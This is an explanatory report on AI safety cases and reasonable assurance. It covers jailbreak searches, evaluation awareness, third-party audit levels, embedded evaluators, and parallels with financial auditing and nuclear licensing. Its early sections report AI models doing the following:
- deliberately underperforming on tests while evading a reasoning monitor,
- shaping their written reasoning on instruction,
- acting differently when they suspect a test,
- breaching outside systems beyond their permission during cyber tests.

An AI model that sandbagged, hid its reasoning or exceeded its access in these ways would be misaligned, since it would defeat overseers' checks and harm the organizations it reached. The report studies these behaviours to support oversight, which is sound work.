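OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them slow and difficult to find. The relevant evidence is how hard capable people tried to find one, because the number of trials without a failure doesn't show how much time and effort an attacker would need. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 GPU-hours on the tested model alone. The search found new ways to get help with writing exploits, which the company says it fixed. Four outside firms found no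 jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

This is fairly good evidence that a jailbreak was hard to find with those methods that summer. The evidence weakens with time, since attackers can share discoveries and will have better tools next year. Every fix also makes the system slightly different from the one the company tested. The company in the worm case made the mistake of not repeating its test after a patch. OpenAI reruns its collection of known attacks and says it is still testing the newest fixes against adapted attacks.

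Another problem is that a model may recognize a test. If it behaves well only when it thinks it is being checked, its good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. A tester could throw those samples out, but 300 clean trials would then become about 150, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 2%. This would also remove only the samples in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated, and Astra has some control over what it writes. When OpenAI instructed models to shape their written reasoning in some way, in passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 150 trials to trust. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of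 misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

When OpenAI removed the coding tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. That makes an improvement more believable, but it doesn't establish that Astra is safe enough.

Models could also deliberately do badly on tests of their capabilities, which would undermine step 1. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. This doesn't prove that Astra would do so unprompted, but OpenAI writes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did.

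### Tests that reached real systems

Testing can itself cause harm, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

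OpenAI had assumed that its agents were cut off from the outside world and from one another. Anthropic's configuration errors exposed outside organizations to what should have been an exercise. Both companies were testing how dangerous their models were, which a duty of care is supposed to encourage.

OpenAI believes, from later testing, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That may well be true, but it shows a weakness in the safety case. Developers often switch safeguards off during tests to see what a model can do without them, which makes the laboratory version the most dangerous one. Steps 2 and 3 of the biological argument address only the risk to the public from the version that customers use.

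The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's tests. Afterward, OpenAI built a test in which agents facing extremely hard security problems could cheat by attacking a nearby system they had no permission to access. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its product safeguards off, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI adds that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in the real world.

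The UK's AI Security Institute soon found some evidence for that warning. It simulated difficult security tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500. A developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 0%, 0.4% or 12% for much the same fault, depending on the scenario and a few words in the instructions.

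The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's behavior depended on believing the scenario was fake, a possibility Astra often considered in its reasoning. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much less worrying. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. A model's belief that it is in a test is therefore poor protection for anyone whose systems it can reach.

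eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its isolation of research systems, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its safety rules. The company now also requires Astra models to pass an alignment test before its staff can use them. It has proposed that developers complete a safety case before a frontier training run, when the older practice was to assess a model before its release.

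A case written that early can't include tests of the model, which doesn't exist yet, and critics found SB 1047's original exemption absurd for that reason. It could, however, include tests of the laboratory. OpenAI had Astra try to break into 22 pieces of software like those in its internal systems. Astra broke into 10, and its predecessor broke into one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software because further barriers surround it. But a developer can run a test like this before training starts, using the strongest model available to check whether the next one would be contained. If the next model is as large an improvement as Astra was, even a good result would need a wide margin to show that the laboratory could contain it.

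### How companies word their conclusions

Developers seldom put a number on the final risk. OpenAI mostly reports whether a model is above or below a threshold. In August, according to Reuters, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety protocol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. In biology, the company concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical because it stayed below the thresholds on all four design tests.

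When a company adopts the stricter safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, gaps in the evidence count in favor of caution. But the same gaps can count in favor of release when the company finds that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Under the "reasonably exclude" test in SB 1047's first draft, they counted in favor of caution.

After the thresholds, OpenAI's leadership had to judge the safeguards. With advice from an internal safety group, it determined that they were "sufficient" for a public launch. The leadership and the group both relied on a fuller report that the company keeps private, partly because it might help attackers. The public can read the test results and the conclusion, but not most of step 4, which connects them.

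Anthropic more often describes the risk itself. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it published something close to a true safety case, arguing at length that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". That report leaves out harm in which malicious human intentions are central, so it wouldn't help with the biological weapon claim.

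Neither "low" nor "very low" is defined. One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and it would be hard to prove either wrong. Without definitions, it would also be hard to prove that Anthropic's own claim is wrong, which makes SB 53's ban on misleading statements harder to enforce against phrases like these.

Anthropic also assesses a model's risk by comparing it with an earlier one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model shows no new concerning properties and isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose a very low alignment risk. This is sensible and saves effort, as long as somebody examined the first model in the chain thoroughly. But small increases in risk can add up. If a company accepted ten new models in a row because each was only 20% riskier than the last (an invented figure),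 the tenth would be about six times as risky as the model it started with. Anthropic does keep some track of this. Its assessment of the risk from Opus 5, as quoted by thezvi, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

### What companies have promised in advance

A company could make step 4 easier to check by saying beforehand how much risk it will accept, and its safety protocol would be the natural place to do so. The organization METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of these protocols in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them.

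The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. One researcher scored the company's document from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

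Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A protocol that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

The totals deserve some caution. The study scores written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it commits to. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a system card, although its protocol committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also check whether a process exists, not whether it is good. The company with two testers and a 40-hour limit could score points for having a clear threshold, even a badly chosen one. SaferAI had helped G42, which finished third, write its protocol. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the document that the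 study had assessed.

These objections apply less to the finding that matters most for step 4, which is that no company scored as much as 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate. That finding concerns what companies have put in writing. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Even the best answers combined reached only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas, so companies would gain less from copying each other here. Stelling and colleagues also found several companies measuring their risk relative to competitors', which could let the whole industry relax its standards together.

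A company that hasn't stated a limit can't show that it stayed within one, so it can only report that its senior staff looked at the evidence and were satisfied.

### Whether this could amount to reasonable assurance

Representative Lofgren argued in 2024 that the science couldn't yet support reasonable assurance, whatever the law required. Two years later, the companies' own documents provide much of the support for this view. OpenAI doubts that it could catch a model that was deliberately failing its tests, and warns readers not to infer reliability from an absence of failures.

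The other view is that critics are asking for more than "reasonable assurance" requires, because justified confidence should be in proportion to the risk. For moderate harms, present methods are good enough. OpenAI tested how often Astra makes unauthorized transactions in situations designed to provoke them, and found a rate of 4.3% under its usual instructions. A company can reduce such a rate, measure it again and have good grounds for saying the model has improved.

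The second view seems right about the words, but a proportionate standard demands more of developers when the harm is a pandemic. Confidence in a safety case should also be lower than confidence in any one of its steps. If a developer can justify 90% confidence in each of the four steps of the biological argument, and their errors are independent, it can justify only about 66% confidence (0.9^4) in the whole argument. In the earlier example, where a developer was 60% sure of being within the permitted risk, the real risk was about 40 times the limit. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.7% sure of every step. After the incidents of 2026, it is hard to believe that anyone is that sure of step 3, let alone of how a model behaves when its situation doesn't look like a test.

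These figures slightly overstate the danger, since a failed step doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. A beginner with a helpful model still has to get materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police. But a developer that wants to rely on those obstacles should put them in the safety case and give evidence for them.

A developer can be right to release a model but have poor reasons for doing so. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by thezvi, supports Anthropic's decision to release that model but argues that the process behind the decision was breaking down. A negligence suit over Opus 4.6 would probably fail if the model never hurt anyone, but Anthropic's grounds for releasing it could still fall short of a strict assurance standard.

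Developers can meet such a standard now by making a narrower safety claim. OpenAI released Astra broadly but reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity abilities for users it has vetted. Step 3 is much easier to defend when the possible attackers are a few hundred identified professionals whose accounts the company can close. On the evidence in the card, a regulator could reasonably accept this kind of restricted access but reject the same abilities in a product open to everyone. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't use this approach, because it can't choose who downloads them.

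## How outside auditors check a developer's claims

Officials and juries can seldom test a frontier model themselves, so they will often rely on someone who has checked the developer's claims about it. Accountants have long checked companies' finances in this way. They gave "reasonable assurance" its meaning in auditing, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence.

ISAE 3000, an international standard, covers claims other than past financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions figures. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor must gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. She can then state a positive opinion. For example, if the company in the worm case claimed to repeat its safety tests after every patch, she would write that in her opinion the claim was correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, she does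 less work, perhaps little more than interviewing staff and comparing figures, and reports that nothing she saw suggests the claim is materially wrong. A hurried reader could mistake this for a positive opinion, though she may have found no problems only because she did so little checking.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. A control might be a rule that two people must approve any large payment. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance about whether there is a "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a significant error. One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion, even if the accounts turn out to be correct. Under a similar rule for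 AI safety, the missing retest could have counted against the company in June, months before the criminal found the fourth weakness.

American securities law also requires a company's own accounting controls to give the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A court that borrowed this definition would have had good grounds for the less strict reading of SB 1047's June text.

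### The audit risk formula

Auditors are taught to plan their work with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts would contain a material error if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls let such an error through, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Suppose she will accept a 5% risk of approving accounts that contain a material error, and she puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%:

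0.05 = 0.80 × 0.50 × detection risk

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5%

There is a 40% chance that an error is present before the auditor starts, so she has to do enough work to catch seven out of eight such errors. If better controls cut control risk to 20%, she could let detection risk rise from 12.5% to about 31%.

Her clean opinions are wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. In 100 such audits, 60 sets of accounts are sound, she catches errors in 35, and she misses them in 5. So 5 of her 65 clean opinions, or about 8%, are wrong.

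In practice, financial auditors mostly rate risks as high or low without calculating percentages, but they base these ratings on long experience of how accounts go wrong. No such record exists for frontier models, which also makes Hand's formula hard to apply to them. To estimate detection risk for biological weapons, for instance, an auditor would want to know how often earlier auditors had cleared a model that later proved able to help a beginner make such a weapon.

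The multiplication also fails if the auditor and the company tend to miss the same faults. If she reuses the company's test questions, she might miss 60% of the faults that its controls missed. The overall risk would then be 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 24%, nearly five times her target.

Even a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model is far too high if the model could help start a pandemic, whereas investors can survive the occasional bad audit. To reduce that risk to 1 in 10,000 with the same inherent and control risks, the auditor could miss no more than 1 fault in 4,000. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, she would have to find every one of about 12,000 planted faults.

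Financial accounts describe a year that has ended, whereas AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Following a protocol, judging it, and judging the model

An auditor can be asked whether a developer followed its safety protocol, whether the protocol is adequate, or whether the model is safe. Auditors have settled methods only for checking whether the developer followed the protocol.

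If a company's protocol promises 40 hours of testing by two employees, an auditor can check that it kept its promise by reading the logs, interviewing the employees and rerunning a sample of the tests. This is ordinary audit work, and Illinois will require it from 2028. The audit can fail if the records are false or the promise is too vague to check, but auditors in other fields know how to handle both problems.

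An auditor needs a standard to judge whether 40 hours is enough. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules written by other people, but frontier AI has nothing as specific. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards to audit against. In the meantime, an outside expert can review a developer's argument and say where it is weak. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR published a review, then an updated one that took into account revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This scrutiny is useful, but it rests on the reviewers' judgment, and equally qualified reviewers might have been satisfied sooner or not at all.

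Checking whether the model is safe is harder still, for the same reasons that developers' own tests are hard to interpret. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. OpenAI similarly advises evaluators to state which claim a test was designed to support. This makes the task manageable, although refuting a claim can be easier than confirming it. One claim that Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert controls during internal use. A single clear example in the records would refute it, but if Apollo finds none, confidence in the claim depends on how thorough the search was.

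Readers may also think an audit answered a harder question than it did. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. A headline saying that a developer had passed its safety audit would invite the same mistake if the auditor had only confirmed the 40 hours.

### AI Assurance Levels

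Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. Their proposal has no legal force. Several of its more than 40 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that would get work if it were adopted, but they also know best what evaluators can currently see.

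They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the overall danger. The auditor might test the public product while staff use a more powerful version with fewer safeguards, or test a model shortly before the company connects it to new tools. A company might also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. A thief who took the weights could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had assessed.

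The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | Time | Access | What it should catch | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Testing several versions of one system from outside, plus some internal information | Glaring faults, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
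| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppiness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
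| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several separately chosen teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company tells her. At AAL-2, she reproduces some of its internal tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds "compute accounting", which means tracking the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large training run the company did not disclose. The paper compares AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side assumes that the other may cheat.

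"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies with billions in revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

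Financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material errors, whether from mistakes or fraud. An AI auditor working at AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her, so the accountants' standard seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. A law that demanded reasonable assurance in this sense might therefore require more than any AI auditor can yet deliver.

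Most existing assessments fell well below that. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model requests and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. They usually examined a model at a single moment and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. Companies took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by a model, among the first AAL-1 audits, but added that an engagement at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit in some other fields.

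Evaluators gained more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from this statement whether the evaluator thinks the missing evidence matters, which they usually can't learn from a system card.

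### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Enron scandal, which led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, shows how an auditor with ample access can still fail. In 2000 Enron, an energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, partly because of its aggressive accounting. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Andersen also took one of its accounting experts off Enron work after Enron complained about him. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million.

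Brundage and colleagues attribute failures like this to auditors' dependence on a few large clients for most of their revenue. That explanation doesn't quite fit Enron, whose $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The pressure seems to have fallen on the partners who handled the account, for whom Enron mattered enormously. An evaluator's size is therefore poor protection against such pressure, and it is more useful to ask what would happen to the people who wrote an unwelcome report.

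Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A company still pays for its own audit, but a committee of its independent directors, rather than its executives, is now responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. Congress also created a board to inspect auditing firms.

Frontier AI has no such rules. Under the White House commitment, companies pick their own auditors, who don't need a government license. For its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside the company, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter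 that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. American rules for financial auditors would probably prohibit Accenture's relationship with Anthropic. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but that doesn't guarantee its independence, since Andersen could also have survived losing Enron as a client.

Nonprofit evaluators that refuse payment from developers avoid part of the conflict of interest, but they still need access, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew that access. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing financial ties, standardizing contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. For AAL-3, they would require funding from someone other than the audited company. They also want a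 body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed.

Financial auditors also have reason to be careful because they can be sued. Investors can sue over false accounts in the documents for a new share issue, and the auditor must then show that it investigated reasonably. The state AI laws appear to give the public no similar claim against a developer's auditor, and ordinary negligence law might not provide one. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their work but was not their client, because they might then owe unlimited sums to people they had never heard of. Many courts now more readily allow claims by people the auditor knew would rely on its report. But the hospital in the worm case never read an audit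 report. Its better argument would be that American courts have sometimes let injured people sue a laboratory that carelessly approved a dangerous product.

Heavy liability could also drive evaluators away, since a small nonprofit can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. This seems a reasonable compromise once such practices exist, but until then it is hard to tell which auditors would deserve protection.

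Secrecy limits what an auditor can publish. Publishing everything may help attackers or reveal trade secrets, but readers can't check a verdict published without its reasoning. A sensible compromise is for the auditor to see the secret material, publish her reasoning without it, and say whether the omissions weakened her case.

Few organizations can check a developer's claims. A CNBC report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that were still getting established. METR has looked into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and is now assessing both companies from the inside. If the law required audits, this scarcity could make auditors more independent, because a company that disliked an auditor's conclusions would have trouble finding another. While audits remain voluntary, the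 company can go without one.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access is useful. Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it.

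By December, both companies had outsiders working under such arrangements or about to start, though the terms differed greatly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

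Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

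Anthropic's arrangement with METR probably meets the criteria for AAL-2 or somewhat better. AAL-3 would require several auditors, years of work and authority to examine anything. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't send away, METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and nothing in the announced terms lets it stop a release.

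OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing. METR plans to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit, agreed to spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults.

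Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can disclose what OpenAI refused to show it, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found an unreleased model attacking outside systems, the public would not learn of it from the report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

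UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only with employees OpenAI has authorized, although it can suggest others. If anyone else at the company approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. That would probably discourage employees with serious concerns. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed their account.

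OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four groups good choices but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the program does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

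OpenAI replied to similar criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

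## Reasonable assurance in nuclear power and medical devices

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can criticize a model, but they can't keep it off the market. American regulators can block nuclear reactors and the riskiest medical devices, and in both fields approval depends on "reasonable assurance". In nuclear and device law, the phrase describes what a regulator must be able to conclude about a product before anyone may use the product, whereas auditors use it to describe the strength of their own opinion.

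### Permission to build and permission to operate

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company may run a reactor only if the regulator finds that it will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The regulator was originally the Atomic Energy Commission and is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress never defined adequate protection, and the commission has long interpreted it as requiring reasonable assurance. Its licensing rule, *Issuance of operating license* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires reasonable assurance that the company can operate the plant without endangering the public and that it will obey the commission's regulations. The applicant has to supply the evidence.

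The standard's first major test concerned an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. In 1956 the commission allowed construction to begin, although its safety advisers were noncommittal about whether the reactor would run safely. The commission later explained that it had reasonable assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit" and would require more assurance before the reactor could operate. Three labor unions sued, arguing that the commission had to be just as sure before construction as before operation.

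The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the unions in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). It held that the commission could postpone its definitive safety finding, because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve some problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk. When it applied to operate the reactor, the commission could not consider how much money the company had already spent.

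Justice William Douglas, dissenting, doubted that officials would be so detached. He wrote that once the company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side, and that no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant'". The commission had admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material.

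The company did get its operating license. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though the accident injured nobody.

### How sure the commission has to be

The case established that reasonable assurance comes in degrees, but did not settle how much assurance the commission needs before a reactor can operate. A later dispute over a plant at North Anna, Virginia, came closer to answering that question. During excavation for the first two reactors, geologists found a fault under the site. The commission's rules classed a fault as "capable", or potentially hazardous, if, among other things, it had moved once in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000.

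The hearing lasted twelve days and produced 2,593 pages of testimony. The best evidence came from saprolite, a fragile material that forms when rock weathers in place. Any movement of the fault would have damaged the saprolite above it, but no damage was visible under a microscope. On the most cautious estimate, the saprolite was more than 500,000 years old. Crystals in cracks that crossed the fault suggested that it had not moved for about 200 million years.

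Local opponents argued that the company had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976). It pointed out that operation "without undue risk" allows some risk, and that the opponents' standard would place too great a burden on applicants. The licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence", which is somewhat more than a bare majority. The court didn't have to decide whether the board was right, because the evidence about the saprolite would have met even the opponents' standard.

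A clear preponderance is a modest standard of proof, but it can protect the public if the claim to be proved is cautious enough. In the earlier example, a developer with only 60% confidence far overshot its risk limit, but the claim that the company at North Anna had to prove already contained a wide margin. A fault that last moved 40,000 years ago is very unlikely to move during a reactor's lifetime, and the evidence went back more than ten times as far.

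Safety margins also help when experts are wrong. The court accepted that North Anna's earthquake design was conservative. In August 2011 an earthquake on another fault shook the plant harder than its designers had assumed, but the reactors shut down safely.

Officials still depended on the applicant for much of their information. In a separate proceeding on whether the company had properly disclosed the fault, a licensing board found several false statements and imposed a $60,000 penalty, which the company contested.

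### When cost counts

Negligence law always considers the burden of a precaution, but nuclear law considers it only for safety measures beyond a required minimum. The D.C. Circuit set this rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a case about safety upgrades at plants that already had licenses. The court held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or when it enforces that minimum. If an upgrade would go beyond the minimum, the commission may weigh its cost and decide not to require it.

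Suppose a flood wall would cost $400 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. Under Hand's formula, a careful owner could leave it out. But if the commission finds that the plant lacks adequate protection without the wall, the owner has to build it or shut the plant. If the plant is already adequately protected, the commission can decide that the wall isn't worth the money.

Much therefore depends on where adequate protection ends. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the commission, went back to court to demand objective criteria and lost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989), decided 35 years after Congress enacted the standard, the D.C. Circuit let the commission define adequate protection case by case, using its engineers' judgment. The commission had argued that a general definition "does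 not exist, and cannot exist, at least not yet".

The group identified a real weakness. If a commission thinks an upgrade is too expensive, it can say that adequate protection doesn't require the upgrade, and without fixed criteria it would be hard to prove that cost influenced the decision.

In practice, the commission presumes that a plant that complies with its detailed regulations is adequately protected, unless new information shows otherwise. Courts have allowed this. Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* summarizes a 1975 decision that the commission need not inquire further into reasonable assurance beyond its safety rules and the environmental review that another statute requires. An engineer designing a reactor therefore has hundreds of specific requirements to meet and rarely has to decide what "adequate" means.

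### Putting numbers on the words

For two decades the commission licensed reactors without estimating how likely an accident was. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, too little was known about power reactors to calculate probabilities. Officials instead made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and required designs that could cope with them. They also relied on "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.

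The first method for quantifying the safety of ordinary commercial reactors appeared in October 1975, in a government report called the *Reactor Safety Study*. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps and multiplies their probabilities. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, both backup generators fail 1 time in 1,000, and the crew fails to restore power in time in 1 case out of 20:

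0.05 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000025, or 1 in 400,000 a year

Analysts repeat this for many sequences and add up the results. The total is unreliable if they omit important sequences or wrongly assume that failures are independent. If a flood could disable both generators at once, so that they fail together 1 time in 50, this sequence becomes 20 times as likely. In 2011, a tsunami disabled backup generators at Fukushima, Japan.

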